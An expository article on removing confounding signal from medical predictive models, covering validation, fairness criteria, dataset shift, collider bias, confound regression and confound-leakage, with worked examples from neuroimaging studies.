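# Removing confounding signal from predictive models: effects on generalisation and on fairness across demographic groups

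## Predictive models, populations and measures of error

A predictive model in medicine takes measurements of a person, such as a chest X-ray, a brain scan or blood results, and estimates something not yet known, such as whether the person has a disease or will develop one. The measurements also carry other information. A brain scan, for example, reflects the person's age and sex, how still they lay, and which scanner produced it. If one of these is correlated with the disease in the training data, the model can use it to make correct predictions, but its predictions may be wrong at a hospital where the correlation differs.

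Researchers call such a variable a confound. Definitions vary, but *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) gives one designed for prediction: a confound affects the inputs, and its association with the outcome in the training sample does not hold in the target population. The target population is the people on whom the model will be used. Deconfounding is any procedure meant to remove a confound's signal from the data or the model. Developers often deconfound in the hope that the model will work better on new people and treat groups more equally. Judging whether it does requires some terms for how models learn, how people test them, and how to measure performance and equal treatment.

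### Training on an average

The measurements that go into a model are its features, and the quantity it estimates is its target. For training, developers collect people for whom they already know both. An algorithm then searches a family of candidate functions for the one with the smallest average error, which Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, write as

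(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where xᵢ stands for the features of person i, yᵢ for the true value of the target, f(xᵢ) for the model's estimate, and L for a loss such as the squared difference between the two. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation. It is the baseline against which researchers compare every method of removal.

The formula counts every person equally, so a group that makes up 5% of the sample supplies 5% of the terms, and a function can do badly on that group with little effect on the average. The formula also ignores why a feature is associated with the target. Suppose most of the patients in a dataset came from one hospital, and that hospital stamps its X-rays in the corner. Using the stamp will lower the average error just as using a visible lesion would. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) describes the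 result as a shortcut, which improves accuracy on test data from the same source but makes it collapse on outside data where the cue is missing.

### Testing on new people

Errors on the training data are usually lower than errors on new data, because a flexible function can fit the accidents of a particular sample (overfitting). In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) drew repeated samples from a trial with 20,207 patients and fitted models for death within 28 days of a trauma injury, using four real predictors and ten columns of noise. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model built on all the data scored 0.815, while models built on small samples and scored on those same samples ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

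Developers hold some people out of training and measure the model's error on them. In k-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into k equal groups, usually five or ten, train on all but one, and test on the one left out. They repeat this until each group has been tested once, then average the results over the k rounds to estimate performance. Collins and colleagues prefer this to a single random split, which wastes scarce data in a small study, adds little in a very large one, and makes it tempting for researchers to repeat the split until they get a result they like.

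This cross-validation is still internal validation, since the test people come from the same source as the training people. If the hospital's stamp is on the training images, it is also on the test images, and using it improves the model's test score. External validation uses people from another place or period. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, associate internal validation with reproducibility and overfitting, and external validation with transportability and benefit. Performance can be much lower in external validation. In a July 2025 review of models for kidney injury in intensive care, *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, only a third of the studies had validated externally, and in those that compared the two, performance on the scale just described often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1.

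As an intermediate option, developers with data from many sites can leave out one whole site at a time. Collins and colleagues cite a model for clinical deterioration in covid-19, built on 74,944 people in nine regions of the UK. With each region held out in turn, its scores ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77, which is reassuring. Even a separately collected dataset doesn't settle whether a model will generalise, however. As Dockès and colleagues point out, if severely ill patients are hard to recruit everywhere, they will be missing from the outside data too.

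### Measures of error

For a continuous target such as age, a common measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimate and the true value. Errors of 1, 3 and 5 years give a mean absolute error of 3 years. This measure is poorly suited to probabilities. If 30% of a population have a disease and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, the right estimate is 30% for everyone, which has a mean absolute error of 0.42. The wrong estimate of zero for everyone has a lower error, 0.30. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call measures with this defect improper and warn against using them to choose models.

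Their worked example for yes-or-no outcomes is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, the 0.5-to-1 scale used above) was 0.91. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. It depends only on how the model ranks the women, so dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though a woman almost certain to have cancer would then appear safe.

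AUROC does not measure calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the people to whom it assigns a 20% risk turn out to have the outcome. ADNEX underestimated risk in this test, with 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its predicted probabilities.

Making decisions with a model also requires a threshold. For ADNEX, clinicians often use 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each one performed on a woman with cancer. At that threshold, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had malignant tumours and 164 had benign ones. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had a malignant tumour. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the disease whom the model flags, here 164 of 460, or 36%. The false negative rate is the share of people *with* the disease whom it does not flag, here 20 of 434, or 5%. A higher threshold would lower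 the false positive rate and raise the false negative rate, so comparing error rates between hospitals or groups means little without knowing the threshold.

### Three criteria for comparing groups

An error gap is the difference between two groups in one of these measures. The choice of measure matters. In an invented example, a model assigns each person a risk of either 60% or 10%, and a clinic sends everyone assigned 60% for further tests.

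| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Risk of 60%, flagged: with disease / without | 36 / 24 | 12 / 8 |
| Risk of 10%, not flagged: with disease / without | 4 / 36 | 8 / 72 |
| Share flagged | 60% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 24 of 60 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 4 of 40 = 10% | 8 of 20 = 40% |
| Disease among those at "60%" | 36 of 60 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
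| Disease among those at "10%" | 4 of 40 = 10% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of people in every group. This one fails because it flags 60% of one group and 20% of the other. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make two objections to the criterion. First, a perfect model would also fail, because it would flag the 40 sick people in group A and the 20 in group B. Second, a model can pass even if it picks people at random in one group. If it flags the 40 sick people in group A and 40 random people in group B, the shares match, but it finds only about 8 of group B's 20 sick people and sends about 32 healthy ones for tests.

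Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds instead, which requires the prediction to be independent of group among people with the same true outcome. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. The example also fails this criterion, because healthy people in group A get a false alarm four times as often as those in group B, while sick people in group B go undetected four times as often as those in group A. Both a perfect model and a model that flags nobody satisfy equalised odds, so closing a gap in error rates does not by itself show that a model predicts well.

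The example passes the criterion of calibration by group. A predicted risk of 60% means a 60% chance of disease in either group, so a doctor can interpret it without knowing the patient's group. The results differ across criteria because the disease is twice as common in group A. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a model can have both calibration within groups and balanced errors only if the outcome is equally common in each group or prediction is perfect.

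Withholding group membership from a model does little to make its predictions fairer, because other features usually predict the group. Hardt and colleagues call this approach "fairness through unawareness". In an X-ray, for example, information about sex is part of the image, so a developer cannot remove it by deleting a column.

### How populations differ

Dataset shift occurs when the distribution of the training data differs from that of the target population. Different kinds of shift need different remedies. X denotes the features and Y denotes the outcome.

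In the mildest case, called covariate shift, the mix of people changes, and with it the distribution of the features, P(X), but the probability of the outcome given the features, P(Y | X), stays the same. Dockès and colleagues note that a flexible model that has captured the relation across the whole range may need no correction, whereas a straight line fitted mainly to young people can be quite inaccurate for older people. Giving more weight to the training examples that resemble the target population can help the straight line. It cannot help if a group is missing from the training data, such as women in a dataset of men, because there are no examples of that group to weight.

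The outcome can also become more or less common while the disease looks the same in those who have it. This is called prior probability shift, or prevalence shift, and it can be corrected by adjusting the predicted odds for the new prevalence. For example, a model trained on equal numbers of patients and healthy people might assign someone a risk of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. In a clinic where 10% of people have the disease, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the person's odds become 4 to 9, a risk of 31%. The ranking of people does not change, so the AUROC does not reflect the error.

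The worst kind of change is in P(Y | X), the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of hospitals that grade the same image by different rules, and they see no clear fix other than calibrating the labels or grading the images again. Patient selection can cause the same problem. Dockès and colleagues simulate a model that estimates tumour volume from a scan whose signal is the sum of the volume, the dose of contrast agent and noise. If patients given low doses rarely enter the training data, the model learns a relationship between signal and volume that fits high doses, and it underestimates tumour volume in low-dose patients.

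Real deployments mix these kinds of shift. Castro and colleagues imagine a model trained on scans of mostly older patients from a high-resolution research scanner, then used in clinics with weaker machines. The images and the patients' ages both change, and the change in age affects how the brain looks and how common different tumours are. Authors also disagree about how to classify scanner differences. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) treats them as covariate shift, while Castro and colleagues put them in a separate category, acquisition shift. The separate category seems safer because the same pixel values may mean something different on a new machine, as they do in the contrast-dose simulation, so their meaning needs to be checked.

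### What people remove, and why

Acquisition variables (scanner, hospital, imaging settings and head motion) describe the measurement, while demographic variables (age, sex, race and ethnicity) describe the person. The distinction matters because age and sex can be among the causes of a disease, whereas the scanner is not. *Explainability Challenges in Medical AI*, from April 2026, makes the same distinction and warns that matching patients to healthy people on sex or ethnicity can hide clinically useful differences, such as the difference between men and women in cardiovascular risk.

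The two kinds overlap. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) observes that head motion in the scanner varies with age and alters the images, so a scan-based marker of brain ageing may mostly measure head motion. But removing one kind does not necessarily remove the other. In June 2026 *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification* reported on models trained with scans from 6,676 people and tested externally on 2,331. Performance still differed between racial and ethnic groups after the researchers had balanced the groups, matched them on demographics and harmonised the scanners.

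People remove these signals for three reasons. The first is interpretation. A researcher who finds that brain scans predict grip strength would want to know that the model has not simply detected who is male. *A generalizable normative deep autoencoder for brain morphological anomaly detection*, a 2024 study of bipolar disorder, removed site and biological effects to make clear which information drove the model's performance. The second reason is generalisation, so that the model stays accurate in a population where the confound behaves differently. The third is fairness, in one of the senses above.

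Removing confounding signal can help a model meet one goal and make it worse at another. In 2024 Komeyer, Eickhoff and colleagues, in *A framework for confounder considerations in AI-driven precision medicine*, separated "pure link" models, which should isolate the relation between brain and grip, from "high-performance" models, which may use any information that improves prediction. In their data, models that used the confounds as features often predicted better than models that used brain features alone, so a researcher who removes confounds to make a model easier to interpret should expect lower accuracy. Dockès and colleagues tried regressing out age, replacing each feature with what remains after predicting it from age, in models that predicted smoking. Predictions got worse in every configuration, including those where the age distribution had shifted and removal might have been expected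 to help. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) found that removing demographic shortcuts could narrow the gaps between groups while maintaining performance on data like the training data. The narrower gaps did not carry over when the data shifted, so a developer could not count on them at a new hospital.

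## What counts as a confound when the goal is prediction

In epidemiology, confounding is a bias in estimating a treatment's effect, which Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, define as arising when treatment and outcome share a cause. In one of their examples, 76.2% of smokers who quit were alive ten years later, compared with 82.0% of those who did not. Age confounds this comparison because older people are more likely both to quit and to die. After weighting the data to make the two groups alike in age, sex, smoking history and other characteristics, Hernán and Robins estimated survival at 80.7% with quitting and 80.5% without.

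Suppose a life insurer wants to predict which of these smokers will die and has no interest in changing anyone's behaviour. If all it knows about a person is that they quit, the best estimate of their chance of survival is 76.2%, and the adjusted figure would be worse. In the textbook view, confounding is a bias in the estimate of an effect, so a model that estimates no effect has nothing to adjust for. UC Davis' *Variable Selection for Causal Inference*, a set of course notes based on the book, likewise notes that a predictive model can include any variable that lowers the error, whereas estimating an effect requires choosing variables by their causal role, and a variable that predicts the outcome very well may be the wrong one to adjust for.

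The textbook view that confounding doesn't matter for prediction has an exception in medicine. A doctor deciding whether to treat someone wants to know that person's risk *without* treatment. If doctors already treat the sickest patients intensively, those patients may have good recorded outcomes, and a model that predicts these outcomes accurately will assign them a low risk. Confounding matters here because the risk without treatment is a causal quantity.

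The insurer's estimate also depends on who was in the study. In a country where young people quit as often as old people, more than 76.2% of quitters would survive. For this reason, *Causal inference I recommend the classical approach* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, argues against treating prediction as fundamentally different from causal inference, since problems of measurement, selection and confounding all return when researchers predict outside their sample.

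### A definition that depends on the target population

Rao and colleagues' definition makes this objection precise because it compares the association between confound and target in the sample with the one in the target population. A confound in this sense does not have to cause the target. To derive a correction, they also assume that the sample and the population differ only in their mix of people, so that people with the same confound and target values have the same distribution of images in both.

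For example, men in a training sample might score higher on a clinical scale than women, although the sexes do not differ in the target population. A model can then lower its training error by giving higher estimates to people whose brain scans look male, and those estimates will be too high in the target population. If men also score higher in the target population by the same amount, sex is not a confound, even though it still affects the scans.

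The same variable can therefore be a confound for a model at one hospital and not at another, and nobody can identify a confound from the training data alone. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not know which associations exist in the target population. Identifying a confound also does not guarantee that removing it will help. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, no method of handling confounds predicted more accurately than a model that ignored them.

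### Unwanted correlates

Many researchers use "confound" more loosely. Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022), in *Confounds in neuroimaging*, call a variable a confound if it correlates with the target and is not of direct interest. Rao and colleagues cite a study of Huntington's disease that adjusted brain scans for scanner, age, sex and head size. The researchers described this as removing confounding effects, without considering whether those variables were associated with the diagnosis. A scanner unrelated to the diagnosis adds noise to the images, and removing that noise may help, but the scanner gives the model no false cue about who is ill.

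The loose definition also includes far too many variables. *Confounder control in biomedicine necessitates conceptual considerations beyond statistical evaluations* (Komeyer, Eickhoff and colleagues, October 2024) compared 130 candidate confounds with grip strength in UK Biobank, a very large British health study. Almost all of them correlated with it to some degree. Weekly working hours had an absolute correlation of 0.25 and age only 0.16, so a researcher going by correlation would correct brain scans for working hours before age. Komeyer and colleagues propose also judging each candidate by its biological relevance, though they concede that the ranking becomes subjective for variables such as bone density and blood pressure.

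A month earlier, in *Correct deconfounding enables causal machine learning for precision medicine and beyond*, Komeyer, Eickhoff and colleagues had called the correlation-based definition faulty because different causal structures can produce the same correlations. They define a confounder as a common cause of the features and the target. A mediator lies on the causal path between them. For example, a drug may prevent heart attacks by lowering blood pressure, and adjusting for blood pressure would hide that part of its benefit. A collider is a common effect of the features and the target.

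The paper does not fully follow its own advice. Total grey matter volume correlates with grip strength at 0.44 overall, but at only 0.22 among men and 0.15 among women. The paper takes this drop as a sign that sex is a confounder, but splitting people by a mediator or a collider can also change a correlation. A better argument is that sex comes before both adult brain volume and grip strength, so neither can have caused it.

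### Collider bias

Adjusting for a collider creates an association that was not there before. The standard example is hospital admission, where either of two unrelated diseases is enough to get a patient admitted. Komeyer and colleagues instead describe two unrelated diseases that lead to admission only in combination, but then every inpatient would have both and there would be no association between them among inpatients.

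In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, diseases A and B each affect 10% independently. The hospital admits everyone who has either disease, and 10% of the others for unrelated reasons.

| | With disease A | Without disease A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Of these, with disease B | 100 (10%) | 900 (10%) |
| Admitted to hospital | 1,000 | 1,710 |
| Of these, with disease B | 100 (10%) | 900 (53%) |

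In the whole population, diseases A and B are independent. Among inpatients, those without A are five times as likely to have B as those with A, because people without A must have been admitted for some other reason, often B. A researcher who studies only inpatients has unintentionally adjusted for admission.

Regressing out a collider has the same effect. Suppose a feature X and a target Y are independent, each with a variance of 1, and Z = X + Y is a consequence of both. The best linear prediction of X from Z is Z/2, so regressing Z out of X leaves

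X − Z/2 = (X − Y)/2.

The adjusted feature contains the target. Its correlation with Y is −0.71, whereas the original feature's was zero. A model trained on it would appear to show a link between X and Y, even though all of the information about Y came from Z. Komeyer and colleagues note that an increase in accuracy after adjustment can be a symptom of this problem, though removing noise can also increase accuracy.

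Adjusting for a variable can create a misleading association even if neither the feature nor the target affects that variable. In a hypothetical example from the UC Davis notes, one genetic variant makes people more likely to smoke and another raises the risk of lung cancer. If a genetic study selects participants on both variants, participation will correlate with both smoking and cancer, so it would pass the correlation test for a confound. But adjusting for participation links the two variants, which adds an association between smoking and cancer that is not an effect of smoking.

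An association created by a hospital's admission rules can still be useful for prediction. Among inpatients, people without disease A are more likely to have disease B, and a model used at the same hospital could rely on that as long as the admission rules stayed the same. The model would fail at a general practitioner's surgery, where patients with and without A are equally likely to have B.

### Models for performance and models for a link

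In February 2024, Komeyer and colleagues distinguished high-performance models from pure link models, which explains why two researchers can disagree about whether a variable is a confound. Komeyer's team predicted grip strength from grey matter volume and regressed different variables out of the brain features. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone.

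| Regressed out of the brain features | R² |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.39 |
| Scan site | 0.40 |
| Age | 0.39 |
| Sex | 0.03 |
| Sex and age | about 0 |

A model that used only sex and age, with no brain scan, reached an R² of 0.60, and adding grey matter volume did not improve it. Predicting grip strength therefore requires only a person's age and sex, not a scan. For research on the brain, the results show that the model with an R² of 0.39 was mostly detecting sex, and that grey matter volume had almost no linear relation to strength once sex and age were accounted for.

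The table also shows that testing confounds one at a time can mislead. Removing age made no difference to accuracy while the features still carried information about sex, but after sex was removed, removing age as well eliminated most of the little accuracy that remained. A researcher who tested only age would have concluded that age did not matter.

There may be no link between the brain and grip strength that is independent of sex. Sex affects testosterone, which affects muscle growth, and muscle mass determines grip strength, so regressing out sex removes some of the biology that connects body and brain to strength. Komeyer and colleagues think the remaining signal is hard to interpret. Removing a variable with little biological connection to strength, such as the length of the working week, does not raise this problem.

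Their September 2024 paper attempts a causal answer anyway. They drew a diagram of the known and suspected causes of grip strength and found ten non-causal paths between grip strength and grey matter volume. Adjusting for age and sex hormones would block all ten, but UK Biobank had no suitable hormone measurements, so they used sex instead. The adjusted model had an R² of −0.01, and they concluded that grey matter volume is not a linear cause of grip strength. They call the conclusion provisional because it depends on the diagram. It also depends on sex being a good substitute for hormones, and they describe it as a coarse one. Their suggestion that this approach can match a randomised trial seems too strong, since randomisation also balances causes missing from the diagram.

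High-performance models still need training and test data that match, including in how the confounds relate to the other variables. For these models, the relevant property of a variable is whether its association with the target will persist where the model is used.

### Will the association persist?

Training data cannot settle this, so a developer has to consider how the association arose.

Weber and colleagues trained models to predict strength from several kinds of brain scan, using data from 970 healthy young adults, and tested the models on 75 others. The combined model had an R² of 0.54, which fell to 0.08 after they corrected for sex. The two figures describe different tasks, because the correction subtracted each sex's average from the strength scores as well as from the brain features. The second model therefore had to predict how strong people were *for their sex*. Its average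 error was smaller, 4.8 points instead of 6.0, because strength varies less within each sex.

Among healthy adults, the association between sex and strength will persist. Men in the training data averaged 125.5 points and women 109.1, on a scale where 15 points is one standard deviation in the general population, and the difference has a biological cause. By Rao and colleagues' definition, sex is therefore not a confound for a model used on similar people. Weber and colleagues agree that it would be less of a concern if accuracy were the only aim, but they wanted a marker for conditions that cause weakness. Among patients with these conditions, illness would account for much more of the variation in strength, and sex probably for less. A model that mainly detects sex would overestimate the strength of a man weakened by a stroke.

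The association between age and Alzheimer's disease will keep the same direction across settings, but its size will often change. Age is a common cause because it both raises the risk of the disease and changes the brain. If a study recruits patients with an average age of 78 and healthy volunteers with an average age of 65, age will separate the groups much better than it would in a memory clinic where nearly everyone is over 70. A model trained on this study will give too much weight to signs of ordinary ageing.

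Matching patients and volunteers on age does not necessarily solve this. It makes the association zero in the sample, but older people in the target population are still at higher risk. The matching has therefore created a confound by Rao and colleagues' definition, and the model will tend to underestimate risk in the oldest people. A developer who wants accurate risk estimates should put the contribution of age back in. It is a separate question whether a scan improves the diagnosis beyond what age already provides. Chyzhyk and colleagues consider that question important because a scan costs far more than asking someone's age.

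Head motion is harder to classify. Patients tend to move more in the scanner than healthy volunteers. If the disease makes people move, motion is a step on the causal path from the disease to the images, not a common cause of both. The association may well persist, since future patients will move too, but it could weaken because a clinic might sedate patients or use a faster scan. A clinic will also need to distinguish patients with the disease from patients with other complaints, who may be in pain or anxious and move just as much. A model that learned to separate still volunteers from restless patients would then give false alarms.

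A scanner used mostly for patients is the clearest confound of the four. Suppose a research hospital scans 90 of its 100 patients on one machine and 90 of its 100 healthy volunteers on another. A model that detects only which machine was used will be right for 180 of the 200 people, or 90%. At a clinic that scans everyone on the first machine, the same model will flag everyone, for a false positive rate of 100%. The association came from the hospital's scheduling, not from any causal link between scanner and disease, so there is little reason to expect it elsewhere. Removing the scanner's effects from the images is therefore easier to justify than removing those of age or sex. However, if a hospital always sends emergency patients to one machine, the choice of machine does help predict how ill they are, and a model used only at that hospital could benefit from it until the hospital changed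 its schedule.

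## Regressing a variable out of the features, and how this goes wrong

Researchers most often remove the effects of scanner, age or sex by regressing the variable out of the features. This takes one simple regression per feature, and any kind of model can use the residuals. But it can make a model appear to perform worse than chance, or far better than it really does.

### The procedure

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, set out the steps for brain scans. The developer takes each feature in turn and fits a linear regression that predicts it from the confound, using only the training data:

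Xⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼC + error,

where Xⱼ is feature j, C is the confound, and aⱼ and bⱼ are the intercept and slope. The developer stores these two coefficients and then replaces the feature, for everyone in the training and test data, with

Xⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼC).

Suppose the confound is age, and in the training data a brain region's volume is on average 6.0 ml minus 0.02 ml per year of age. The expected volume at 70 is 4.6 ml, so a 70-year-old with 4.4 ml gets an adjusted value of −0.2 ml. The same two coefficients give a 50-year-old in the test data with 5.1 ml an adjusted value of +0.1 ml. With several confounds, each regression has several slopes.

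In the training data, the adjusted features have exactly zero linear correlation with age. Some correlation usually remains in the test data, because the coefficients were estimated from other people's data. The method also requires the confound's value for every new patient. Age is easy to obtain, but when the confound is the scanner, a scanner that was not in the training data has no coefficient.

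### Losing real signal

Snoek and colleagues divide the useful information in a feature into true signal, which is related to the target but not to the confound, and confounded signal, which is related to both. Regression removes all of the confounded signal, whatever produced it. If patients are older than healthy volunteers and the disease shrinks a brain region, some of the shrinkage will be correlated with age, and regressing out age will remove it even though the disease caused it.

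A short calculation gives the size of the loss. Let the target Y and the confound C each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r. Let the feature be X = aY + e, where e is noise, so that the confound has no effect on the feature at all. The slope of X on C is then ar, and regression leaves

a(Y − rC) + e.

The variance of Y − rC is 1 − r², so the target's contribution to the feature loses a fraction r² of its variance. The loss is 9% when the correlation is 0.3 and 81% when it is 0.9.

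Snoek and colleagues predicted gender from brain scans of 217 people. They wanted to know whether local differences in brain structure were informative beyond men's larger average brain size. Brain size correlated with gender at about 0.6, and it alone predicted gender with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 was chance. After they regressed out brain size, using only the training data in each round of cross-validation, performance fell, as expected, but stayed above chance.

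### Why the fit must leave out the test data

Many earlier studies fitted the regression once, on the whole dataset, before cross-validation. When Snoek and colleagues did this, some of their models performed significantly worse than chance. In a simulation with 1,000 features of pure noise and a confound perfectly correlated with the target, accuracy fell to 0%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

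For example, suppose a dataset has one feature, measured in ten patients and ten healthy volunteers, and a confound that coincides with the diagnosis. Regressing the confound out of the whole dataset makes the feature average exactly zero in both groups. If we then hold out a patient whose adjusted value is 0.9, the other nine patients must average −0.1, while the volunteers still average zero. The model learns that patients have slightly lower values, so it classifies the held-out patient as healthy. If the held-out value is −0.9 instead, the other nine average +0.1 and the model learns the opposite rule, which is also wrong for the held-out patient. The model misclassifies the held-out patient in this way whenever the adjusted value is not zero.

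Real confounds are less extreme, but the bias grows with the number of features and with the correlation between confound and target, and it can hide a real effect. In a 2013 study of how the brain represents rules, researchers could not predict the rule from many brain areas once they had regressed out reaction time. Snoek and colleagues suspect that this happened because the regression was fitted to the whole dataset, since researchers in a later study handled reaction time differently and could predict the rule from many areas.

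Fitting the regression only on the training part of each round brought accuracy on pure noise back to 50%. More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021) tested both procedures on new people in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*. They predicted sex from functional connectivity, which measures how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together, and regressed out brain size and age. The table gives AUROCs.

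| Regression fitted on | Cross-validation, 377 people | 54 new people |
|---|---|---|
| No regression | 0.874 | 0.835 |
| Whole dataset | 0.417 | 0.685 |
| Training part of each round | 0.595 | 0.685 |

Both procedures have the same score on new people, 0.685, because both final models use a regression fitted on all 377 people. Only the cross-validation estimates differ. Fitting the regression on the whole dataset gave an estimate of 0.417, which is below chance, for a model that worked moderately well. The score of 0.685 is imprecise because it comes from only 54 people, but it is much closer to the other procedure's estimate of 0.595 than to 0.417.

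More and colleagues also tested the model on 484 people aged 6 to 85, scanned on a different machine. The training sample was aged 22 to 37, so the stored coefficients might have been wrong for the new people. The model scored 0.637 with the stored coefficients, 0.635 with the regression refitted on the new sample, and 0.541 with one regression fitted to both samples together. With another set of features, which measured activity within single regions, the joint fit did best, scoring 0.614 against 0.549 for the stored coefficients. However, those features were still correlated with brain size, so the gain may have come from the confound. None of the options reliably solved dataset shift.

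Software can enforce the separation between training and test data. *Julearn* (Hamdan, More and colleagues, 2023) describes a free library that refits the regression in every round of cross-validation by default.

### Variants of the method

A straight-line fit misses a confound's curved effects. If a feature equals the squared distance of a person's age from 50, and ages in the sample are spread evenly from 20 to 80, the best-fitting line is flat and regression removes nothing. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026), a study of unmeasured confounders, found a similar problem in simulations, where strong nonlinear confounding could remain even when its linear part was weak. Developers can add squared terms and products of confounds to the regression, or replace it with a flexible model. A flexible model needs more data and can remove more of the real signal.

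A linear classifier can also fail to recover a variable from the whole dataset but succeed within parts of it. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) examined neural networks after edits that limited how well a linear classifier could recover a concept from their internal representations. On a set of short biographies, most editing methods met the limit overall, but linear classifiers could still recover the concept when fitted separately to examples with the same label.

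Fitting the regression only to healthy people can prevent it from removing disease effects along with age effects. Suppose healthy people lose 0.02 ml of a brain region per year, and patients have 0.5 ml less than healthy people of the same age. If the patients are older, a line fitted to everyone will be steeper than 0.02 ml per year, and subtracting it will remove part of the disease's effect. A line fitted only to healthy people has the right slope and preserves the full 0.5 ml, provided that age affects both groups alike and the healthy group spans the patients' ages. *A generalizable normative deep autoencoder for brain morphological anomaly detection* estimated age and sex effects in a training set of young adults and subtracted them from a separate bipolar dataset, so the corrected values for any older patients depended on extrapolation.

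When the regression is fitted only on healthy participants, the features can still be correlated with age across the whole sample, because the older group also has the disease. This variant therefore does not separate the sources of information behind a prediction, and Snoek and colleagues left it out of their comparison for that reason. It is better suited to preserving the effect of disease than to proving that age plays no part in the prediction.

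**Adjusting the target.** In *Reliability and predictability of phenotype information from functional connectivity*, Dafflon, Moraczewski and colleagues (2024) regressed age and sex out of cognitive and personality scores and deliberately left the brain features unadjusted. Their regression included interactions of sex with age and with age squared. As with Weber and colleagues' sex-corrected strength scores, the adjusted target is relative, so anyone who needs the actual score must add back the expected value for the person's age and sex. The approach suits continuous targets better than diagnoses, because a yes-or-no outcome is no longer binary once an expected value is subtracted from it. The regression must still be fitted on the training data only. Snoek and colleagues expect that fitting it on the whole dataset would bias results downwards here too, and suggest this may be why one study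 failed to predict personality from brain activity.

**Many correlated features.** Some datasets have far more features than people, and many of the features carry nearly the same information. Aliverti, Lum and colleagues (2018), in *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling*, look for a simplified version of the data that stays as close as possible to the original while having zero covariance with the group. If X is the table of data, with one row per person, and Z is the group, they minimise

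‖X − SUᵀ‖² subject to (SUᵀ)ᵀZ = 0,

where U holds a small number k of patterns across the features and S holds each person's score on each pattern. They prove that the solution has two steps: find the k patterns that best summarise the data, then regress the group out of the scores. A developer therefore needs k regressions instead of one for each of perhaps thousands of features.

Aliverti and colleagues used the method to adjust brain images of 1,056 adults for the scanner used, and records of more than 6,000 criminal defendants for race. They describe the resulting predictions as statistically independent of the group, but their guarantee covers only models that are linear in the features, and even for those they derive only zero covariance. Zero covariance makes a linear score's average equal across groups. If the scores are more spread out in one group, a high threshold will still flag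 a larger share of its members, so the method does not ensure demographic parity. Aliverti and colleagues note that nonlinear models could still use any remaining dependence, and to reduce it in the defendants' data they added products of features before the adjustment.

### Confound-leakage

With a nonlinear model, regression can also *add* information about the confound to the features. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) named this problem and demonstrated it systematically. It differs from ordinary data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training, and fitting the regression on the training data alone does not prevent it.

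A feature might record whether a person has a certain abnormality on a heart trace, with 0 for no and 1 for yes, and average 0.30 in group A and 0.34 in group B. Regressing out the group subtracts each group's average from its members' values.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average before subtraction | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| "No" becomes | −0.30 | −0.34 |
| "Yes" becomes | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Average after subtraction | 0 | 0 |

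Both averages are now zero, so the linear correlation between feature and group is zero. But every value now belongs to only one group. A decision tree, which makes predictions by applying a series of thresholds, can split the values at zero, then separate the groups by splitting the positive values at 0.68 and the negative values at −0.32. With 100 people in each group, the best guess from the original feature identifies the group correctly for 104 of the 200. After the regression, the tree identifies it correctly for all 200. A linear model cannot do this, because its output only rises or only falls as the feature increases, while the four values, in increasing order, belong to B, A, B and A.

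If 80% of group A have a disease and 20% of group B do, the tree can now diagnose 80% of people correctly by identifying their group alone. Cross-validation will not reveal the problem, because subtracting the stored averages gives the same four values in the test data. The model will fail in a population where the disease is equally common in both groups, which deconfounding was supposed to prevent.

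Hamdan and colleagues simulated this mechanism. When a yes-or-no feature was perfectly balanced between groups, nothing leaked and the AUROC stayed at 0.50. They then swapped two values in each part of the data, which made the group averages slightly different, and the AUROC after regression rose to 1.00. Any feature recorded with limited precision, such as age in whole years or a questionnaire score, carries the same risk. In another simulation, they regressed a random target out of an unrelated feature. R² rose from −0.08 to 0.70 when the feature was rounded to one digit, but stayed far below zero without rounding.

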